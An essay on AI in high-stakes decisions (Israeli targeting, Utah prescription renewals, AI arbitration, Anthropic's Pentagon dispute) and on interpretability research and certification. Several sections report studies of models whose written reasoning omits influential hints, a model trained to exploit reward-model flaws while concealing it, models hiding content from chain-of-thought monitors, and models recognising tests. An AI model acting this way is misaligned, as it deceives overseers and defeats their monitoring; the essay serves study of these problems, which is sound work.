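Fortune (2024) described an Israeli system called Lavender that reportedly helps people choose targets, whereas much of the coverage of AI in war had been about robots that fire on their own. According to +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’*, the system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks of the war in Gaza. Officers did not have to check thoroughly why the machine had chosen someone, according to a passage quoted by Longreads (2024). One source said he and his colleagues often spent about 20 seconds on each target, just long enough to make sure it was a man.

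The Israeli army disputed this, saying that it uses no AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and that Lavender is a database for comparing intelligence sources, not a list of people to attack. It also said that analysts examine each target independently. Outsiders cannot inspect the system, so they have to weigh the anonymous sources' claims against the army's own account.

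If the magazine's account is correct, opacity was only part of the problem. Its sources said the army went ahead after a check of several hundred names showed that about one in ten was mistaken. At that rate, a list of 37,000 would contain about 3,700 people listed by mistake, which the army could work out without looking inside the system. An explanation of each entry might have helped officers find the mistakes, but not in 20 seconds. The objection here is that the officers' involvement met the demand for a human decision in name only.

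### Prescriptions in Utah

Utah has let AI make a small medical decision by itself. Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes the first state-approved programme in the US in which AI takes part in decisions to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions. If the system approves a renewal, it sends the prescription straight to the pharmacy. The state's agreement with the company, Doctronic, lasts 12 months.

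The safeguards mainly check results. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a physician must review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs before the system can act alone in that class. After that, reviewers examine a random sample of about 10%. Doctronic told Deseret News (2026) that its system matches physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time. Checks of this size will catch common errors but may miss rare ones. If one renewal in 1,000 were dangerous, there would be a 78% chance that the first 250 included no dangerous ones.

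The main legal worry Dinsmore identifies is that the system practises medicine, which the law reserves for licensed professionals. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* instead describes prescription renewals as routine, guideline-based administrative tasks that slow clinics down. If that is right, the physician gives up little judgement by delegating them. That description is less convincing when a patient's kidneys have begun to fail since the original prescription, because somebody then has to notice that the renewal is no longer routine.

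Such a patient might be safer if the system could see her medical records. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) examined whether the pilot should require this access. The issue is what information the system has, since even a perfect explanation of its reasoning would not reveal a test result it never received.

### An arbitrator that gives reasons

The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator does give reasons. Arbitration is a private alternative to court in which the parties agree to accept an arbitrator's decision, called an award. The association launched the tool in November 2025 for construction disputes that can be decided on documents alone. According to its *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, both sides first confirm that the AI has summarised their case correctly. The AI then drafts an award that cites the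 evidence, and a human arbitrator revises and signs it.

The association says this is not a black box, but the reasons stated in a draft award need not match the process that produced the draft. The parties also never see the draft, so they cannot tell how much of the final award is the human arbitrator's work.

Few people have chosen the tool, and by March 2026 it had not produced an award, partly because both sides must agree to use it, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). This is weak evidence of a moral objection, since companies may just be avoiding an untried procedure. The law firm also reports a more principled doubt among practitioners, who think that judging witnesses and reaching a just result require human judgement.

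A California bill would give that kind of doubt legal force. Arbitrators could not delegate their decisions to generative AI and would have to take full responsibility for their awards, according to GovBuddy's summary, *SB 574*. The rule would govern who decides, however well the AI's reasoning can be explained. The state Senate approved the bill in January 2026, Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reports. A writer in the Daily Journal predicted that an earlier version would make the AI arbitrator virtually unusable, but an arbitrator who really reconsiders each AI draft could argue that she has delegated nothing.

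A Canadian case separates the two objections more clearly. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* describes how a Quebec court set aside an award in which the arbitrator had relied on legal authorities that an AI had invented. The award did contain what looked like legal reasons. The court held that people who choose an arbitrator are entitled to have that person decide, and it took the invented authorities as proof that he had in effect delegated his authority. If he had checked the sources and they had been real, the AI's part in drafting would not by itself have been enough to annul the award.

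None of these disputes put anyone's life, liberty or health at risk. If lawmakers and judges insist that a human decide the cost of building work, they will probably insist that a human decide whether someone goes to prison for six years.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 Anthropic, a leading AI developer, had to explain publicly why it would not let its models run autonomous weapons. The US military was already using the models widely, and Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon wanted permission to use them "for any lawful purpose". Anthropic refused to drop two exceptions, for mass surveillance within the United States and for fully autonomous weapons.

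In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gives different reasons for the two exceptions. He calls mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values, an objection that would still apply if the models improved. On fully autonomous weapons, he writes that today's systems are "simply not reliable enough" and that the necessary guardrails do not yet exist. He accepts that such weapons may prove critical to national defence, and says Anthropic offered to help make the systems more reliable.

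Amodei's stated objection to the weapons was therefore about reliability and oversight, not principle. He does add that, without proper oversight, they cannot be relied on to exercise the critical judgement that soldiers show every day. That sounds closer to Heyns, but Heyns thinks no machine could ever make up for lacking that judgement, whereas Amodei treats the lack as a reason to wait for safeguards. He was speaking publicly during a contract dispute, and a company that hopes to keep a customer has some reason to say "not yet" instead of "never", so he may not have said everything he believes.

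The Pentagon's reply was about who should be in charge. Emil Michael, a senior official, accused Amodei of wanting "to personally control the U.S military". According to Amodei, the Pentagon had also threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and to use the Defense Production Act to force it to remove its safeguards. He called the threats contradictory because the first treats Anthropic as a security risk and the second treats its models as essential to national security.

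Amodei's statement does not mention opacity, but he connected it with reliability in an earlier essay on interpretability, where he argued that developers cannot set firm limits on the behaviour of models they do not understand. If he is right, an explanation of the drone's software could be evidence that the drone will work as intended in the next town. A false explanation would then be worse than none, because it could persuade a commander to trust a weapon she should not have used.

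## Laboratory tests of whether explanations of AI models are true

A false explanation can read exactly like a true one, so researchers have to compare the explanation with what the model does. One way is to change an input and watch the output, as the engineers did with the woman's postcode. Researchers can also scramble the model to erase everything it learned, then check that their method gives a different explanation. Or they can build a model with a known fault and see whether they can find it using the method.

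Most of the recent tests use language models, which generate text. The models in these tests did arithmetic, answered exam questions or wrote verse, and did not make sentencing or targeting decisions. The tests can show that a method gives false explanations, but a method that passes might still fail on a drone's software.

### Heat maps

The simplest way to make a heat map, which colours the most influential parts of an input, is to use a gradient. For each pixel *x*ᵢ in a camera image, the software calculates

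∂*y* / ∂*x*ᵢ

This is how quickly the network's score *y* for "fighter" would change if the pixel became slightly brighter. The software then colours the pixels with the largest values. If it coloured the pipe in the picture of the man on the roof, investigators might conclude that the network had mistaken the pipe for a rifle.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) whether saliency maps depend on the network at all. They replaced the trained weights of an image-recognition network with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting nearest the output, and made new maps at each step. This destroyed what the network had learned, so the maps should have changed a great deal. The maps from two popular methods, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, hardly changed when the layers nearest the output were randomised. The researchers also trained a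 network on pictures with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of those labels. Some methods still gave maps much like those for a network trained on the correct labels.

Adebayo and colleagues noticed that some of the maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in a picture without having learned anything about its contents. People find such maps convincing because they outline the objects people would look at themselves. An investigator who saw the pipe traced could blame it, even though the method would also have traced it for a network with random weights.

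Plain gradients and ordinary Grad-CAM passed the tests, which means only that their maps depend on the network. A stricter check is to cover the highlighted pixels and see whether the score falls. But the score may fall because a black patch is unlike anything the network saw in training. The engineers who changed one postcode to another avoided this problem, because both versions of the file were ordinary.

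Even a faithful heat map shows only where the important pixels are, not how the network interpreted them. A bright patch over the pipe could mean that the network took it for a rifle, or that it recognized a tool but also registered that the man was crouching like a soldier.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

To find out what the network made of the pipe, researchers have to study its internal activity, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. One way is to train a probe, a small program that recognises a concept from this activity. For the court's system, engineers could record the activity for thousands of files, note which side of the river each defendant lives on, and look for weights *w* that make the sum

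*w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ

high for one side and low for the other, where each *a* is one number in the chosen layer.

Suppose the probe is correct on 98% of files it has not seen before. The network's activity then contains the information, but the system may not be using it, because traces of the postcode in the file could survive inside the network without affecting the prison sentence. To test whether the system uses the information, the engineers can remove the pattern that the probe found and let the network finish its calculation. If the sentence drops from six years to four, the pattern was affecting it.

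A probe can detect only the concepts that researchers choose to look for. They could instead examine every neuron and record what it responds to, but for years most researchers thought this was hopeless. The problem, which Anthropic (2023) described in its work on small language models, is that many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. In one image network, for example, a single neuron responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so concepts have to share neurons.

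Researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder of this kind is a second network, which learns to rewrite the first network's activity as a sum of patterns:

*a* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₘ*d*ₘ

Here *a* stands for all the numbers in a layer. Each *d* is a fixed pattern, called a feature, and each *f* is the strength of that feature for the current input. There are many more features than neurons, but the training penalises the autoencoder for using many at once, so most strengths are zero. Researchers then read the passages that activate a feature most strongly and label it, for example as "sick relative".

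The label may be wrong, and the sum may leave something out because it only approximates the activity. In *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind investigated what was missing. They trained several detectors to recognise harmful requests from the internal activity of Gemma 2, one of Google's open models, then tested them on kinds of request absent from the training examples, including some worded to trick the model.

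An ordinary probe was almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar requests. A detector that used one autoencoder feature could not learn the training examples. One that used about 20 features did well on familiar requests but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. An ordinary probe trained on the autoencoder's approximation of the original activity also did worse on unfamiliar requests. The approximation had apparently lost information that was in the original activity. The researchers decided to give autoencoder research a lower priority.

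This weakens the case for using these features to explain grave decisions, because the loss mattered most in unfamiliar cases, where people would most want an explanation. The probe that performed better is not a substitute, because it can show that the network encoded a patient's poverty, for example, but not how that affected who got a hospital bed.

### How a model added two numbers

Knowing which features are active does not show how they combine to produce an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tried to trace this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model Anthropic released in October 2024. They built a replacement model in which 30 million features stand in for the neurons. For each prompt, they calculated how much each active feature strengthened or weakened the others, and left out the links that made little difference. The result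 was a diagram of how the prompt led to the next word of the answer.

The diagram describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, the researchers changed activity inside the original model and observed the output. In one case, the model completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". The diagram included features for Texas as an intermediate step. When the researchers suppressed these and put in features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model had worked out the state before the capital, rather than only recalling that Dallas goes with Austin.

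They used the same method to study how the model adds 36 and 59. It followed two routes at once:

- One route estimated the size of the answer. Features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 led to a feature for a sum near 92.
- The other route dealt with the last digit. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 led to a feature for a sum ending in 5.

The model answered 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. The researchers then asked how it had reached that answer. Its reply described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, the method children learn at school. When the researchers traced how the model produced 95 in that conversation, they found the same features for estimating and for last digits as before.

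The last-digit feature was also active in unexpected places, such as when the model predicted the year of an article in volume 36 of a journal whose numbering counts from 1959, because 1959 plus 36 is 1995. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998, which ends in 8, as 9 plus 9 does. So the feature does affect the model's answers.

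Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned separately how to add and how to explain addition. Its explanations imitate those in its training text, where people describe carrying the 1. Nothing in the training required the model's explanation to match how it adds.

The model's stated reason misdescribed how it got its answer, but still justified that answer, since anyone who follows the school method can confirm that it is 95. In arithmetic, that is nearly all one needs. The woman in court is worse off because her system might print "two earlier convictions" only because judges' written reasons often mention them, and nobody can check a six-year sentence by recalculating it.

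### A diagnosis the model had not yet named

In the other example, the researchers described a 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure was 162/98, and her liver enzymes were slightly raised. They asked the model which one other symptom a doctor should ask about, and it answered "visual disturbances".

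That is a sensible question if the doctor suspects pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy that raises blood pressure. The word was not in the prompt, but the features that usually respond to it were active before the model had written anything. The pregnancy contributed most to activating them, followed by the blood pressure. They then activated features for other signs of pre-eclampsia, including the disturbed vision in the answer. Features for other diagnoses, including disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts, were also active, but more weakly.

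When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the model's most likely answer changed to asking about a loss of appetite, which is common in those bile disorders. The model had given pre-eclampsia as the reason for its original answer, which in this case agreed with the tracing. A doctor could use such a causal account because she can check each step against what she knows about the condition.

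The researchers chose a textbook case, and they warn that it does not justify trusting a model's medical answers without an expert. The results were less clear in a harder case, a 45-year-old man with a month of growing tiredness, breathlessness and swollen ankles. The model suggested asking about chest pain, which it wrote would point to an urgent heart problem. The tracing showed features for heart failure, which the swollen ankles and breathlessness had activated, and features for a blocked blood supply to the heart, which had only weak links to any of his symptoms. Lindsey and colleagues could not tell whether the model had compared the two conditions, or whether the danger it mentioned had influenced its suggestion. The model's stated reason might be true, but the best available method could not confirm it or rule it out.

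### What the tracing leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, and they think even these capture only a small fraction of what the model was doing. A court using a method with that success rate could partly explain about a quarter of its sentencing decisions and would have to decide what to do about the rest.

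Some of the gaps have known causes. The replacement model does not reproduce the original exactly, and the researchers can measure the difference but not interpret it. Their method also takes as given which earlier words the model draws on at each step, known as its attention. In one example, they found that an important step worked by changing this attention, so it did not appear in their diagram. In the sentencing case, such a diagram might show that the postcode lengthened the sentence but not why the system picked the postcode out of a forty-page file.

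Intervention tests also have limits. To get a clear effect, the researchers sometimes had to make a feature several times stronger than it was in the original prompt. A model pushed that far outside its normal range may react in ways that reveal little about its ordinary behaviour. The researchers regard changes in the model's output as the most important check, because some of the internal effects follow automatically from how they intervene.

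Researchers can also test an explanation method on a model with a planted fault, because they already know what the method should find. Anthropic had trained a model to exploit known flaws in the programs that score models during training, without disclosing that it did so. One of those programs supposedly preferred poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for such flaws. It was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, but in only one of the same 100 texts when they removed the conversational format. Suppressing this and related features cut the probability of an unrequested extra verse from about 48% to 12%. The method had found a motive that the model did not disclose. But the researchers knew the motive beforehand, whereas an investigator examining the court's system will not know whether there is anything to find.

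### The return to single neurons

A replacement model can itself be wrong, so in 2026 several groups went back to studying the original neurons. In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reported that neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as autoencoder features do, and that researchers can trace circuits directly through the neurons. In October, Cammarata's essay described neural networks as "already clean".

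Cammarata argues that researchers misread the evidence for superposition. According to *Media Monitor*, he now thinks that the famous neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape that both share. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he and his colleagues treated each neuron's strong positive and strong negative activity as separate halves, since each can do a different job. They estimate that roughly 90% of these halves have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons.

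He warns against relying too much on the 90% figure, because it depends on how weak a response can be and still count, and on what counts as a single job. For example, one neuron responds to the *Titanic* and, more weakly, to other voyages and to steam engines. Whether it has one job or three is partly subjective.

Descriptions that predict something are better evidence. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write a short description of each neuron, then gave it to another model, which used it to predict whether the neuron would fire on a passage. The predictions were right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This comparison is fairly easy, since even a description as crude as "American states" would distinguish a passage about Colorado from most random passages. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and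 replaced its strong activity with the values its description predicted. This undid 73% of the damage that such a replacement could undo.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron fires on two seemingly unrelated questions, one about password-cracking software and one about the Gospels. In both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John", for the program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The researchers found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They tested their interpretations by switching neurons off and by moving the neurons' output to other layers.

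They also found that one usually has to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. So even if nearly every neuron has a readable job, explaining one answer may involve a great many of them. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a November 2026 post by a group writing as inneratom-ai, estimates how many. The group tested 23 open models, keeping only the most active neurons for each token and allowing the same small loss of accuracy that Tigges and colleagues had accepted. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest version to 21.5% in the largest. But because the largest version has many more neurons, the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

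Keeping the model's predictions accurate in general takes about 286,000 neurons for a single token, and reading their descriptions at one a second would take more than three days. Most of those neurons may have no bearing on whether the sentence is six years or four, and researchers can pick out the ones that do, as Arora and colleagues did for their circuits. But an explanation short enough for a judge then depends on researchers having correctly decided which neurons to leave out.

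Older evidence against explaining networks by their individual neurons still holds for the networks tested. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, explanations based on individual neurons were less complete and harder for people to understand than those based on combinations of neurons. Cammarata thinks later changes in how engineers build networks have made neurons easier to interpret. If so, whether a court can explain its system may depend on the system's age and design.

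Readable neurons are also not always the most useful. In a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text, and the neurons usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. But they did help an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in a model. Finding hidden behaviours is closer to what an investigator of the court's system would need, though it falls short of a true account of every sentence.

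### How often models mention what influenced them

A judge or doctor would find it far easier to read what a system writes than to study its neurons. Many language models now write a chain of thought, a series of steps, before the final answer. These steps may not show how the model reached its decision, even though they look like a record of it. The model that added 36 and 59 described its method inaccurately, but it gave that explanation only after answering.

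In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often a model's written reasoning omits something that influenced its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions twice, once plainly and once with a hint. Some hints were innocent, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. Others were improper, such as an answer supposedly obtained without authorisation. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably influenced it, so the researchers checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint. They also corrected for switches that would have happened by chance.

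When Claude 3.7 Sonnet had used a hint, it mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. For the improper hints, the figures were 20% and 29%. If a sentencing system behaved like Claude, and the term prosecutors requested had swayed 1,000 of its sentences, about 750 of the written explanations would not mention the request.

Longer explanations were no more reliable. Claude's reasoning averaged 2,064 tokens when it left out the hint and 1,439 when it mentioned it. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model in settings where a hint pointed to a wrong answer that earned full marks. The model learned to give the wrong answer more than 99% of the time, but in five of the six settings its reasoning mentioned the hint in fewer than 2% of cases.

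Lindsey and colleagues found something similar by tracing a model's internal computation. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for five times the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot calculate on its own, and told it that someone had got 4 by hand. The model wrote out what looked like a calculation and gave the cosine as 0.8, but the tracing showed that it had got this number by dividing the suggested 4 by 5. When the researchers suggested other answers, its reasoning led to those instead. On an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, the model did take the root of 64, as it had written, and a wrong suggestion did not change its final answer.

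These experiments share a weakness. A model can use a hint in a multiple-choice question without writing anything down, so its written steps may have been unnecessary. Written reasoning should reveal more on harder problems. *Chain of Thought Monitorability (2025)* explains that a language model passes information through a fixed number of layers for each token. If a chain of reasoning needs more steps than that, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, much as people use paper for long multiplication. The text is then part of the process that produces the answer, though it can still be incomplete or misleading.

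OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* supports this view. In 24 test environments, observers could generally tell more about what a model was doing when it reasoned for longer. This is compatible with the finding that Claude's misleading explanations were longer, because OpenAI measured whether an observer could detect particular properties of the model's behaviour, which is often possible from an incomplete account. A reader might notice that the sentencing system is about to recommend an unusually long term without learning that the postcode is the cause.

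### Reasoning that models no longer write down

The argument from working memory depends on how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down, and by late 2026 models could do much more. In September, *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reported that safety researchers thought OpenAI's new model, Astra, did less of its reasoning in visible text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had joined others in 2025 in asking developers to report such changes.

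In December the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, published measurements in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports the figures in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Without writing any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could only solve problems that would take the student about 6 minutes.

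Nobody knows how many minutes of competition mathematics are as hard as deciding a prison sentence. But the hospital's choice between two patients may only require comparing a dozen blood values and a scan, and a model that can do 40 minutes of mathematics unaided might well make that comparison without writing any of it down. Any explanation it wrote would then be like its account of carrying the 1, which might be true but wasn't needed to reach the answer.

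The institute also told models to leave particular content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but still had difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words. The test shows what models can do when instructed, and there are no figures for how often this happens in ordinary use. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the paper behind the institute's post, that some properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening faster than they expected.

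Ordinary technical progress can make a model's written reasoning harder to monitor. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, an OpenAI study, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that models solve more problems without written reasoning as they get better at predicting text in their initial training, and that some design changes have the same effect. Later training by reward, and training on text that other models wrote, can increase a model's control over what its reasoning contains. The researchers acknowledge that these two abilities are imperfect measures of whether people can trust the written reasoning, but they expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor by reading it. A hospital that replaced its system with a more capable one might therefore get better decisions with less reliable explanations.

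Some researchers think written reasons are worth having even if they are not faithful. In *Follow the Norm*, Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) gave three small models 100 dilemmas, such as whether to tell someone about a partner's secret debts, and found that the models' reasons diverged systematically from the actions they chose. They still recommend keeping the reasons as a record for auditors. Like Lazar, they think people can hold officials to account without knowing what those officials were thinking. They also say that even a reason made up afterwards reveals which norms a model learned in training.

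The comparison with officials works best when someone is accountable for the reason. If a judge writes that she gave six years because of two earlier convictions, an appeal court can hold her to that reason, and she will have to treat the next defendant with two convictions the same way or explain the difference. A sentencing system's printed reason does not bind it in this way. The court could adopt the reason as its own and check it against the law, but to learn whether the convictions affected the system's sentence, someone would still have to delete them from the file and run the system again.

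## What could be certified before a model is given a grave decision

Certification is a warranted statement, made before use, that a system will behave within set limits in the conditions where people will use it. A court deciding whether to adopt the sentencing system therefore needs to know about sentences the system has not yet produced. When engineers delete the woman's convictions from her file and run the system again, they learn only about her sentence. Similarly, investigators might prove that the drone fired because it mistook a pipe for a rifle, and still not know what it will do when a man on crutches comes into view.

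A certificate based on understanding the model would have to meet four conditions:

- The account of the model must be faithful.
- It must be complete, with nothing important left out. An account of how the drone recognises rifles is not enough if it also fires on anyone who runs.
- It must cover unfamiliar situations, such as a village where people carry hoes.
- It must still be true after the developers update the model, or the certificate must lapse.

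The woman's lawyer needs much less. A faithful account of how the postcode affected her sentence would help an appeal, even if it left out half of what the system computed and was out of date the next day.

### What testing alone shows

A regulator can test a system without understanding it. Suppose the system fails in a share *p* of cases. Suppose also that the trials are independent, so that one result tells us nothing about the next, and representative, so that they contain the same mix of cases as real use. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is then

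(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If the system passes all *n* trials, the regulator can be 95% confident that its failure rate is no higher than 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), the rate at which a clean record would be 5% likely. For large *n* this limit is about 3/*n*, because ln 0.05 is close to −3. Three hundred clean trials therefore show that the failure rate is below about 1%, and showing that it is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*, so the regulator would need about 47,000 trials to show that the rate is below one in 10,000.

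By this rule, if Utah's physicians found nothing wrong in the first 250 prescription renewals, they would know only that the rate of dangerous renewals was below about 1.2%.

Running software on 30,000 stored cases is easy, but finding 30,000 cases with known right answers can be very hard. A hospital that has to choose which of two patients gets an intensive-care bed 500 times a year would need 60 years of records, and medicine would have changed long before then. If the patient sent to the ordinary ward died, the records also wouldn't show whether the intensive-care bed would have saved him.

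Some claims are easier to test because nobody has to know the right answer. To find out whether the court's system uses postcodes, engineers can take 30,000 old files, change only the postcode in each and compare the sentences the system gives before and after. Any difference counts as a failure. Next year's defendants will probably resemble last year's, so the old files are reasonably representative. The test would not, however, detect a system that inferred a defendant's neighbourhood from the name of her school.

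### Battlefields and rare diseases

A system's overall failure rate is an average over the situations it will face:

overall failure rate = *q*₁*p*₁ + *q*₂*p*₂ + … + *q*ₖ*p*ₖ

Each *q* is the share of cases in one kind of situation, and each *p* is the failure rate there. Suppose the drone passes 30,000 trials in clear weather. In the war, 1% of its encounters are in smoke, where it fails one time in ten. The smoke alone causes one failure in 1,000 encounters, ten times the rate the trials seemed to rule out.

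Armies cannot know these shares beforehand, and their enemies try to change them. If fighters learn that the drone spares people who carry stretchers, some will start carrying stretchers. The trials are also less independent than they look. If an army films 30,000 encounters in a week of exercises with the same forty actors on the same few roofs, it gets much less evidence than it would from 30,000 independent encounters.

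Hospitals may know quite well what share of patients have a rare disease but have too few cases to test a system on. If a disease affects one in 10,000 intensive-care patients, 30,000 trials will include about three patients with it. Even if the system is right about all three, its failure rate for that disease could be as high as 63%, by the same 95% standard. To show a failure rate below one in 10,000 for these patients, the hospital would need 30,000 of them and would have to search about 300 million admissions to find them. A certificate for the system as a whole could therefore be accurate but provide almost no information about how reliable the system is for these patients.

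Language models may also recognise a test and behave differently in it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the dangers of the company's own models, lists as a limitation that awareness of being tested may be more common than the company believes. If a model can tell that it is being tested, the test is not representative, however realistic it looks to people.

Understanding a model's mechanism may help with this problem. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, draws on Anthropic's work on test awareness in a Claude Sonnet model. The most effective method in that work was a simple one, activation steering, in which researchers add a chosen pattern to a model's internal activity. Testers could use it to suppress the pattern for "this is a test" and see whether the model's behaviour gets worse.

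Understanding the mechanism can also help testers choose what to test. If engineers know that the drone relies on long objects, they can stage most of their trials in farming villages and on building sites instead of in an empty desert. They might find that the hospital system's prediction depends almost entirely on oxygen and kidney function. If the rare disease kills through its effects on those two, the evidence from common diseases partly applies to it. If the disease distorts the oxygen reading, the hospital knows not to use the system for these patients. All these inferences require a complete account of the mechanism, since a factor that the engineers missed could matter most in the cases they did not test.

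### Proofs from a model's mechanism

Some researchers have tried to replace trials with mathematical proof. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2024) trained 151 very small networks to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks were one-layer versions of the transformer, the design behind most language models. On average, they gave the correct answer for about 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs.

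The researchers found that the networks all worked in roughly the same way. A network gives each number a weight that grows steeply with its size, so that 41 gets about 3.4 times as much as 40, and then copies the number with the most weight. They used this mechanism to prove how accurate a network must be at least:

| Kind of proof | Approximate computing operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
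| Check every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Use part of the mechanism | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the mechanism | 2 million | 70.2% in one version, almost nothing in others |

The middle proof takes little computation because it checks only inputs with at most three different numbers. For networks of this design, a network that is right on the relevant simple inputs is also right on the more varied ones. The shortest proofs guarantee less because they replace parts of the network with a simplified description and have to assume the worst about whatever it leaves out. The drop from 99.92% to 70.2% is therefore a rough measure of how incomplete the description is, which heat maps and written reasons don't provide.

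Assuming the worst weakens a guarantee much more in larger networks. When Gross and colleagues simplified four parts of the calculation separately, the errors they had to allow for were orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the guarantee became worthless. Suppose each layer of a network could enlarge an error by 10%. After forty layers, the proof would have to allow for an error 45 times as large as the original, even if in practice the errors nearly always cancel out. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors do not build up.

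Their networks also lacked components that most modern ones contain, which they left to later work. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) cites two follow-up studies and presents the method as a way to grade explanations by the tightness and length of the resulting proofs. This helps compare two explanations of a model, but it falls far short of guaranteeing how a drone would behave.

Larger proofs would also need an exact definition of success. That is easy to give for a model that picks the largest of four numbers, but nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels show a fighter. Gross and colleagues also assumed that every input was equally likely. They say that the method extends easily to other distributions, but for a weapon somebody would have to specify how likely each input is, which the army does not know.

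Proofs are easy to reuse after a model is updated. Each one combines an argument that holds for any network of the same design with a calculation on one network's weights, so engineers can keep the argument and repeat the calculation. If the update has replaced the old mechanism with a different one, engineers will see the guaranteed accuracy fall. Trials are harder to reuse, because if engineers used the failures in old trials to guide the update, passing those trials again is weak evidence about new cases.

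### Several explanations for one behaviour

A proof about a model is only as good as the account of the model it relies on, and more than one account may fit. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied networks small enough to list and check every candidate explanation of certain kinds. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed "exclusive or", which gives 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

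A program can check whether exactly one of two inputs is 1 in several ways. It could check that at least one input is 1 and then that they are not both 1, or it could check for "only the first" and "only the second" and combine the answers. To test whether the network followed a given method, the researchers changed an intermediate result in the method, made the matching change inside the network and compared the outputs. Two different methods passed this test perfectly, and the researchers could locate each of them in several different groups of neurons. They also tried first finding a part of the network that did the whole job and then interpreting it, but this too produced many perfect but incompatible answers.

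In the case of the woman in court, one expert could testify that the system used her postcode as a sign of poverty, and another that it used it as a sign of gang activity. If both accounts pass every available test, the court cannot tell which one is the reason for her extra two years. Méloux and colleagues mention the pragmatic response of requiring only that an explanation predict the system's behaviour or let people change it. That could be enough for a certificate, because the army does not need to choose between two accounts if both imply that the drone will never fire on a person with raised hands.

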